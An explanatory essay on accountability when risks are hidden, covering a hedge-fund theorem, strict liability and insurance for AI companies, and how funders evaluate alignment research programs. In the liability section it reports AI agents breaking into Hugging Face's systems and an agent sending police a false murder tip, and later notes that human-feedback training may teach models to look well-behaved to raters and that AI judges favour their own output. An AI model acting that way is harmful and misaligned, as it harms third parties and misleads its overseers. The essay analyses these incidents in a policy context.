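Oz finds an event that has a 10% chance of happening each year, such as a stock market crash. He sells 110 million options at 10 cents each, and each option pays its buyer $1 if the event happens that year. He uses the $11 million from these sales and his investors' money to buy $110 million in government bonds that pay 4%, which leaves $1 million for an office. In a year without a crash, the fund earns 15.4% before expenses, and Oz makes more than $3 million. If the market crashes, he owes the option buyers $110 million and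 his investors lose nearly everything.

The chance that Oz has five good years in a row is:

0.9^5 ≈ 59%

Suppose investors can choose among 10 skilled managers who earn the same return safely and 100 imitators like Oz. After five years, all 10 skilled managers and about 59 imitators should have perfect records. A manager with a perfect record then has only about a 14% chance of being skilled, up from 9% at the start.

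In *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), they prove a general version of this. Let x be a manager's return divided by the return on a benchmark such as government bonds, so that beating the benchmark by 10% gives x = 1.1. Someone without skill who wants to match a skilled manager's record over T years can choose bets for which:

chance of matching the record ≥ 1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

A fair bet that multiplies your money by 1.1 when you win, and loses everything otherwise, must win about 91% of the time, so an imitator who makes such a bet every year has at least a 39% chance of beating the benchmark by 10% ten years in a row.

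The second half of the theorem is that imitators earn fees at least as high as skilled managers do, relative to the returns each can expect to deliver. With a $100 million fund, a 5% benchmark and standard fees, a skilled manager would earn over $80 million in ten years, and an imitator could expect more than $40 million.

The theorem assumes that managers face no penalty for losses and can trade options at fair prices on an asset whose price follows a standard random pattern. It also assumes that the skilled manager never falls below the benchmark and that investors judge managers by their returns without seeing their investments. The result about fees concerns averages, so a cautious imitator might not want to take the risk. Foster and Young note, however, that an imitator could spread the risk by running several funds.

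Postponing the bonus doesn't solve the problem. An imitator who has to wait ten years still has a 39% chance of collecting about $43 million, in addition to yearly management fees.

Penalties don't work either. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million and loses it if the fund collapses. Skilled managers who could double the money would want a fee above $10 million, because they could earn that much by investing the deposit themselves. An imitator has an even chance of collecting the fee or losing the deposit, so the bet is also worth taking if the fee is above $10 million. Any penalty large enough to deter risk-neutral imitators would deter skilled managers too. The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from imitators by their returns alone. Investors also need to see what the managers are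 doing with the money.

An AI company can benefit from hidden risk in a similar way. Suppose two companies release equally capable models every year. One spends six months testing each model, while the other skips the tests and accepts a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe. The second company has about a 90% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and it reaches the market sooner every time. Investors who looked only at sales and safety records would prefer it. Foster and Young point out that a fund manager who sincerely mistakes luck for skill is just as dangerous to investors as a fraud. Likewise, a company that sincerely underestimates its risk is just as dangerous as one that knowingly hides it.

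The theorem's numbers do not apply to AI companies, because they depend on a market that sets a fair price for risk, and no market prices the danger a company adds by skipping six months of tests. The victims also differ, since Oz ruins people who chose to invest with him, while an AI catastrophe could kill people who had no say. But the remedy still applies, because outsiders can examine a company's tests, safeguards and near misses, which are the closest equivalent to a fund's investments.

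### Strict liability for AI

Lawmakers face the same choice between results and procedure. Under ordinary negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a court has to judge its conduct. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts.

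Strict liability is attractive for AI because courts have no settled standard of reasonable care. A company that must pay for any harm has a reason to find the best precautions itself, including ones that no regulator has thought of. That reason exists before any disaster occurs, so the law can improve the company's behavior even if nobody ever sues. Desai argues in *‘Strict liability’* that adopting this rule would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit.

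The idea gained support in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Porcaro (2026) argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI fits a category American courts already have, the ultrahazardous activity, because it creates some risk that no precaution can fully remove. Blasting with explosives is a traditional example.

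By October the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) predicted conflicts over who would pay. Senators from both parties wanted civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. In December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that liability should fall on AI companies before their chief executives (Insurance Journal, *AI Liability Should Fall First on AI Companies, Not CEOs*, 2026).

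Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Developers who let anyone download a model can't control what people do with it, so they might stop releasing models this way. A company that has to pay for its customers' mistakes might also prefer to do those customers' work itself.

Liability for results also requires someone to discover the harm and trace it to its source. Porcaro cites a report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. An Anthropic agent tried to fill out American visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its logs. Strict liability alone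 could discourage companies from looking for such incidents, since they are less likely to have to pay for the ones they don't find. The White House responded by ordering the leading AI companies to disclose all known incidents of this kind, a procedural rule that liability for results would need anyway.

### Harms too large to pay for

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $500 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $10 billion in expected harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The threat of a lawsuit is even weaker if the catastrophe would leave no working courts.

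Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues for three legal changes to make companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. In 2024, Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. In one example, releasing a system creates $9.5 billion of expected harm to other people. If the release also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident that signals the same danger, extra damages of $95 billion for that incident would cover the $9.5 billion in expectation, and the company could afford to pay them.

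Large damages for near misses would reward companies for avoiding them, and near misses happen often enough to matter to managers. But courts would have to estimate how close each incident came to catastrophe, which evaluators can't yet do reliably for AI. The size of the damages would also give companies a strong motive to hide incidents.

Another solution is to make companies buy insurance for damages greater than their assets. Full coverage in the example would cost at least $10 billion, so the $2 billion safeguard would pay for itself if it lowered the premium enough. The company would pay now for a disaster that might never happen. The insurer would have good reason to inspect the company's safeguards before setting the price, so liability for a distant result would lead to regular scrutiny of procedure.

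No insurer could pay $10 trillion, though, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. One faulty model could also harm thousands of insured businesses at once. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, reports that insurers are pulling back from AI and proposes four government measures to build up the AI insurance market. Allen worries more about businesses adopting AI too slowly without insurance than about catastrophic risk.

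An insurer that covers AI catastrophes may pose the same danger as Oz, the fund manager in Foster and Young's example, because it collects premiums every year and faces ruin in a rare bad one. Unless regulators check insurers' reserves, the one with the lowest premiums may be unable to pay claims after a catastrophe.

The Price-Anderson Act partly solves this problem for the American nuclear industry. It requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, and all of them must contribute to a shared fund if the damage from an accident exceeds that coverage. This gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the law also caps the industry's liability, so operators still don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents, and the government also relies on inspections.

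### Mixing the two

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) examine how intelligence agencies should combine accountability for results and procedure. The preparedness paradox affects these agencies too, because a government that acts on a correct warning can prevent the predicted event and make the warning look wrong.

People accountable for results may improve the score without improving the work. Managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they changed the dates of shipments and paid early for services to make earnings rise steadily, at a cost to the company. Intelligence analysts could similarly raise their accuracy by making more predictions about easy questions. People accountable for procedure may instead put their effort into appearing rigorous.

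Stronger incentives may also change only the kind of mistakes people make. If a company punishes its safety reviewers for missing dangers, they can protect themselves by holding back almost every model, and if it punishes them for delays, they can approve almost everything. Neither response makes them better at telling dangerous models from safe ones. Tetlock and Mellers argue that improving that judgment takes better analysis or information, and that an agency has to measure its accuracy systematically to know whether it has improved.

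They also observe that whether people prefer accountability for results or for procedure depends on whom they trust. Critics of big business suspect that companies' hiring procedures are a facade and demand numerical targets, while critics of public schools distrust teachers and demand test scores. People who distrust AI companies may favor strict liability for the same reason, even though the results of AI safety work would still be hard to observe.

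Tetlock and Mellers concluded that nobody could work out the best system from first principles, and recommended experiments with systems that reward both results and procedure. Both later worked on the forecasting experiment, in which the group judged on both did well. The experiment weighted the two equally for that group on every question, but an AI company could vary the weights. It could judge the engineers who maintain a classifier mostly by how many dangerous answers get past it, which they can measure every week. It would have to judge a decision to release a model mostly by procedure, because the worst consequences might take years to appear.

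Banks have used another kind of mixture since the 1970s. Traders are paid more when they make more money for the bank, but only within limits on how much risk they may take. A trader who breaks the limits can be fired even after making a large profit. This addresses the problem of managers like Oz, provided that the bank can see what its traders hold and estimate how much they could lose. AI companies can't yet estimate the risk from a model nearly as well, so for now their limits would have to concern things that an outsider can check, such as whether independent testers finished their work before the company's own staff began using the model.

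## How funders judge alignment research

Alignment research may not matter until AI systems are far more capable than today's, so donors have few outcomes to check. They still have to decide every year which projects to start, continue or drop.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest donors in the field. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025 across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million the previous year. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to some students connected with Stanford who wanted to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. Their program began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

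Such a grant relies on a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to produce its effect. Engineers join the program, learn to do research and get jobs they would not otherwise have got. They then discover something useful, and AI companies apply it in time to prevent harm. A funder can observe the early steps but has to take the last ones largely on trust.

| Stage of the grant | Evidence the funder can get | What the funder has to judge |
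|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | The applicants' past work | Whether the research would lower the risk |
| Estimate of value | Costs and number of trainees | How many would have entered the field anyway |
| Decision | Forecasts and specialists' opinions | How large a chance of failure to accept |
| Progress check | Hires, papers and other milestones | Whether the milestones matter |
| Later assessment | Careers, citations and use by companies | What would have happened without the grant |

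### Putting a number on safety work

A cost-effectiveness model turns the theory of change into a calculation. For a training program, the first part might be:

additional researchers = trainees × share who go on to work in AI safety × share of those who would not have done so otherwise

Suppose a program costs $1 million and trains 40 people, and 80% of them go on to work in AI safety. That gives 32 researchers, whom the funder can find and count. The last share is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

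| Share who would not have entered the field otherwise | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | $62,500 |
| 25% | 8 | $125,000 |
| 5% | 1.6 | $625,000 |

The cost per additional researcher varies tenfold across the rows, even though the program and its alumni are the same in each. To compare the program with a grant for something else, the funder must also estimate the value of each researcher's work, and there is even less evidence for that.

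Such assumptions can be hard for outsiders to trace. One reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* could not tell where a tenfold difference in researchers' ability came from, because every ability setting they found in the published code was one.

Coefficient Giving estimated that its recent grants to programs that help people into high-impact careers would create about $5,500 of social benefit per dollar, and called the numbers "early and uncertain". If that estimate were a thousand times too high, the grants would still produce $5.50 of benefit per dollar. An estimate this large can make almost any such grant look worthwhile, so it is more useful for ranking grants than for deciding whether to make them.

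A funder that picks the proposals it rates highest also tends to pick the ones it has overestimated most. If 100 proposals were equally good and the funder's estimates varied at random, every proposal at the top of the list would be there because it was overestimated. Coefficient Giving says in *Hits-Based Giving* that it suspects its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to prefer the safer of two grants.

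### Betting on a few large successes

Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to make up for the rest. Coefficient compares a $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so it regards them as equally promising. When Open Philanthropy first described the idea in 2016, it said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

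Coefficient supports this approach with examples from the history of philanthropy, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which people now credit with saving about a billion lives. It also lists its own disappointments, including grants for genetically altering mosquitoes to fight malaria, which have advanced the science but have not yet saved lives. The historical examples come from a search for highly successful gifts, so they show that such successes happen but not how many failures to expect for each.

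If a funder expects most grants to fail, one failure is almost no evidence against the funder. Suppose a good funder picks successful projects 10% of the time and a poor one 5% of the time, and we initially think a particular funder is equally likely to be either. One failed grant lowers our confidence that the funder is good from 50% to 48.6%. Twenty failures in a row lower it only to 25%, while a single success raises it from 50% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of telling the two funders apart by their success rates, we would need about 435 grants from each. Coefficient makes about that many technical safety grants in two years, but it would also have to know which grants had succeeded.

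*Swinging for the Fences*, written for Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Coefficient's money, concedes that a funder learns less from failures when failures are common. Hits-based giving can also become an excuse, because a funder whose grants have all failed can always say that the big success is still to come, much as a useless safety team can invoke the preparedness paradox.

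The quality of the decision matters more than the result of any one grant. Coefficient's staff ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its goals and how much harm it could do if it were badly misguided. They won't fund a project unless they're sure what success would look like. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the specialist closest to the work. Coefficient doesn't require its staff to agree, because it thinks compromise filters out unusual ideas. That is a reasonable argument for boldness, but this approach relies heavily on one person's judgment.

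### How accurate the forecasts were

Coefficient checks that judgment by asking staff to put probabilities on what they expect from a grant. They might give a 70% chance that a group will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. After the date passes, or when the grant comes up for renewal, the person who made the forecast usually marks it true or false.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported on 2,850 of these forecasts, of which staff had scored 743. The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%. A Brier score has three parts, and they show where the accuracy came from:

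Brier score = uncertainty of the questions − resolution + calibration error

0.217 ≈ 0.250 − 0.037 + 0.004

Calibration error is small when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and Coefficient's was small. Resolution, which measures how well forecasters separate events that will happen from those that won't, was only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. The staff judged their own uncertainty well but could not predict much better than chance which milestones a grantee would reach. Prieto suggests that one reason is that they made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes.

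The staff were overconfident when they felt nearly certain. Events they gave more than a 90% chance happened only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight such forecasts. Another 602 forecasts had come due but had not been marked true or false, and those may differ from the ones staff scored. People who score their own forecasts may also resolve unclear cases in their own favor.

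These figures are four years old and cover every cause Coefficient Giving funds, including farm animals and housing. Coefficient still uses forecasts internally, but in February 2026 it decided to close its fund for outside forecasting work. GiveWell, which recommends grants in global health, publishes its forecasts on the page for each grant, so outsiders can check them.

Better scores would not solve the larger problem, because most of the forecasts are about early steps in the theory of change. Prieto gives the example of an 80% chance that Coefficient would want to renew a grant. A forecaster could predict renewals accurately for years while the grantees' research had no effect on the risk from AI.

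### What later reviews counted as success

The Long-Term Future Fund made small, speculative grants, many of them to individuals. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had become of 23 of its grants, worth $803,650, at least two years after they were made:

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
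| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30% to 40%, which was disappointing at first sight but might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. By number of grants, 11 of 23 (48%) met or exceeded expectations. If the six unknown grants had all succeeded, the figure would be 74%. When Sempere followed up, some grantees who had seemed to produce nothing turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so it would be wrong to count the unknown grants as failures.

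Sempere's grades also depend on what counts as success. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere graded the grant as more successful than expected, but noted that its value depends on whether the videos lead people to become researchers or donors, which is hard to measure. Sempere graded a grant for a community center in Moscow as successful as expected, based largely on the organizer's account.

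The review covered less than 3% of the grants the Long-Term Future Fund eventually made. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the old fund had made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, when it closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers retired the name because the fund's record mostly reflected particular people's judgment, and the new team had not yet earned that reputation. Giving What We Can says in its donor guide, *Effective Altruism Funds*, that it assessed the old fund in 2023 and has not yet assessed the Transformative AI Fund.

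Training programs mostly count papers and careers. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists 446 fellows, more than 150 papers and over 7,400 citations. *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety* reports that a "shallow retrospective" found about 80 people who had moved into full-time roles. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay looked up more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programs and found that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, while more than 10% had gone on to another fellowship.

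None of these figures shows how many people would have entered the field anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programs and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, or chosen its measures of success before a group of trainees began. Only two published the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. MATS was among the most open programs. In its survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people with that much commitment may well have entered the field another way.

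Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. The programs already have their application scores, and much of the later evidence, such as where people work, is public. Suppose that after eighteen months, 80% of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety, compared with 70% of those just below it. The program would then deserve credit for about ten of those 80 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 290 people on each side of the cutoff, so several programs would have to pool their data.

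One commenter who has worked with a similar program objected that its organizers run it mainly for the best three participants in a group of 15, and that nobody that strong narrowly misses the cutoff. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a way into the field without help. A funder could decide whether to pay for ten more places by comparing applicants near the cutoff, but the results would be weaker evidence about whether the program should exist. Ryan Kidd of MATS added that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster. A comparison could also measure this if it included how long each applicant took to find a first job.

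Even a well-measured effect on careers doesn't show that a program reduced risk. If an employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the program has changed who does the job but not how much safety research gets done. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programs in 2026, in a field with a greater shortage of experienced managers and mentors than of junior researchers.

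### Success that hides a failure

A safety project can attract users, citations and money for years without lowering the risk, whereas a business that makes something useless eventually runs out of customers. The people running the project may never find out that it failed. This is known as hidden failure, and it differs from the failures that hits-based funders expect because nobody records it as a failure.

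A project can also do harm without anyone noticing. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that three alumni described their work as AI capabilities, and that two of them were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Those two may be making Anthropic's models safer, more powerful or both, and a count of alumni with jobs at leading AI companies would not show which.

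Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways in which alignment work could increase the danger:

- It may advance the abilities of AI systems more than it advances safeguards.
- It may make people feel safer than they are, so that they neglect other precautions.
- It may make a system safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for everyone else.
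- It may make a system more obedient to an owner who wants to do harm.

The third problem arises because a developer bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $5 billion, and a disaster would cost the company $20 billion and the world $1 trillion. At a 30% chance of disaster, the company expects to lose $6 billion, more than it would earn, so it holds the model back. If alignment researchers lower the chance to 10%, the company expects to lose only $2 billion, so it releases the model, and the world now faces an expected loss of $100 billion. Guest and colleagues still think alignment work is very valuable overall, provided that funders guard against these problems.

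### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known argument over whether safety research backfired concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick which of a model's answers they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Alignment researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to do what people want. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

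Paul Christiano, who led early work on the method at OpenAI, defended it in a January 2023 essay, arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have a basic solution working. He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI, because companies could get nearly as good a product by training models to imitate good answers, and because someone else would have developed the method as human feedback became more valuable. He added that holding it back might have made later progress more sudden, since people would have underestimated what the models could do.

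His critics answered that ChatGPT showed the public and investors what language models could do, and that human feedback was a large part of why people found it so easy to use. On this view, alignment researchers helped start the race they feared. Some also worry that the method teaches a model to seem well-behaved to its raters, which would give them a false sense of security.

An example from Guest and colleagues shows why both sides can point to evidence. OpenAI first used human feedback to train GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. A tester found that this version, which OpenAI never planned to release, tried to satisfy any request. When the tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field, by name. OpenAI then used more human feedback to make the model less harmful. The same method made the model more or less dangerous depending on which answers people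 rewarded.

The dispute is mainly about what would have happened without alignment researchers. If companies would have developed the method a year later, those researchers are responsible for a year's worth of its effects, both good and bad. A defender who says that it would have happened anyway can reduce the blame, but must then claim less credit for the benefits too. Nobody can observe how 2022 would have gone with a chatbot trained only on examples, so the size of the effect remains a matter of judgment.

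Uncertainty about whether a project does more harm than good is worse for a funder than uncertainty about its cost. Suppose a project reduces risk by 10 units but also adds some risk by speeding up AI. If it adds 9 units, it is slightly worthwhile, and if it adds 11, it does net harm. A funder who can't tell which is true doesn't know whether to support the project even if it is free. In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd cited the disagreement over RLHF as a reason that evaluating a safety program takes deep knowledge of the field as well as skill in measuring careers.

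### Four remedies

Spreading money over rival agendas keeps a funder from putting it all into one that fails. Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of change for AI and supports work that seems good across many possible futures. Suppose one of ten agendas will work and nobody knows which. A funder who backs only one has a 10% chance of choosing it, while a funder who backs all ten is certain to support it, but with a tenth of the money. Which approach is better depends on whether a tenth is enough for the agenda to succeed. Spreading the money doesn't reveal which agenda is working, and if some agendas do harm, it guarantees that they get funded too.

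A funder can also divide decisions among several people. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers are distributing much of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several evaluators each rank the projects. Funders then choose which evaluators to follow, and in what proportion. This reduces the harm from any one evaluator's blind spot, unless the others share it.

Agreeing in advance on what would end support takes little effort and makes a bad result harder to explain away. One commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit argued that the criteria can be as complex as the funder likes, as long as they are clear before the study starts. The condition should concern the work's effect, because milestones such as papers and hires won't reveal a hidden failure. For example, a funder might stop paying for a tool that examines a model's activations if auditors who use it find no more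 planted faults than auditors who only talk to the model. But a fixed condition can end a project too soon. A funder who had insisted on 20 trainees in the first group would have dropped the program that became MATS.

Outside reviewers have less reason to be generous, but they are hard to find in such a small field. A commenter on the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends or former colleagues of the people giving it. Coefficient's chief executive discloses that his wife works at MATS, which Coefficient has funded. Kidd says that Coefficient has investigated MATS in detail several times but has never published the investigations. He would like to see an independent evaluator for AI safety and would fund one himself if that were not an obvious conflict of interest.

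Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because publishing a mistaken one could hurt a grantee who had taken a reasonable risk. Funders could publish totals and methods without naming individuals, which would at least let outsiders check how the funders reached their conclusions. Even an unofficial audit can lead an organization to publish more. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, said that Thomas-Walters's post had prompted it to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding.

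Payment after results would let funders wait for more evidence before judging. The wiki page *Long-Term Future Fund* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten's plan to list projects on an impact market if the blog had not funded them. Investors would buy shares whose value would depend on how well a project did. There were five potential buyers for successful projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund. If a project costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of success, investors break even when a buyer will pay $500,000 for a success. Investors have a reason to predict well, and the buyer doesn't pay for failures.

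The buyer still has to recognize a success, and for alignment research that may be no easier after five years than at the start. Impact shares also can't be worth less than zero. If the same project had a 10% chance of doing great harm, investors would lose only their $50,000 if the harm occurred, the same amount they would lose if the project achieved nothing. They would have no financial reason to avoid harmful projects. This is the same problem as with Oz the fund manager, with the public bearing the harm. A buyer could refuse to pay for any project that had carried a serious risk of harm when it began, but that would require judging how people made the decision as well as its outcome.

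### AI systems as reviewers

Coefficient's staff have begun to use AI tools for grant write-ups and cost-effectiveness calculations. AI models can also search more widely than a busy reviewer. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch assessed 18 AI safety proposals, running an average of 78 searches for each. Sempere relied on brief searches and found very little about six of 23 grants, so AI search could make retrospectives much more complete.

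The forecaster estimated the chance that each project would achieve a chosen result by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the money or all of it. For the campaign group ControlAI, the result was 250 members of parliament from G7 countries other than the US supporting its statements. Full funding of $1 million raised the estimate from 39% to 70%. For AI Safety Camp, a training program, the result was recognized safety organizations adopting two pieces of its work, and $50,000 raised the estimate from 16% to 26%. ControlAI's estimate rose more in total, but the camp's rose more than six times as much per dollar. The two results may differ greatly in value, so neither comparison shows which grant is better.

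The post, written by someone who works for FutureSearch, uses results that involve outside adoption as a stand-in for impact, and acknowledges that the two are different. A project with a hidden failure could score very well. Nobody can check the forecasts until the end of 2028, and even then they can check only the forecasts for the amount of money each project actually received.

AI reviewers may also be biased, since language models used as judges tend to favor their own output. A funder who let a model rank proposals could therefore favor applicants who had used that model to write theirs. Removing applicants' names would not help if the model responds to writing style.

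Before relying on a model to grade proposals, a funder could test whether it favors those written by AI. Experts and the model would grade the same set of proposals, some written by people and some by AI, and the funder would check whether the model gave the AI-written ones higher marks than the experts did. Using a model from a different company might reduce the bias, although models trained on similar text may have similar biases. Until a model passes such a test, funders can safely use it to find a grantee's papers, check the arithmetic in a cost-effectiveness model and list objections to a theory of change, because a person can verify each of these. Deciding whether the research would make AI less dangerous is harder to delegate, because funders don't have a reliable set of right answers to test the model against.
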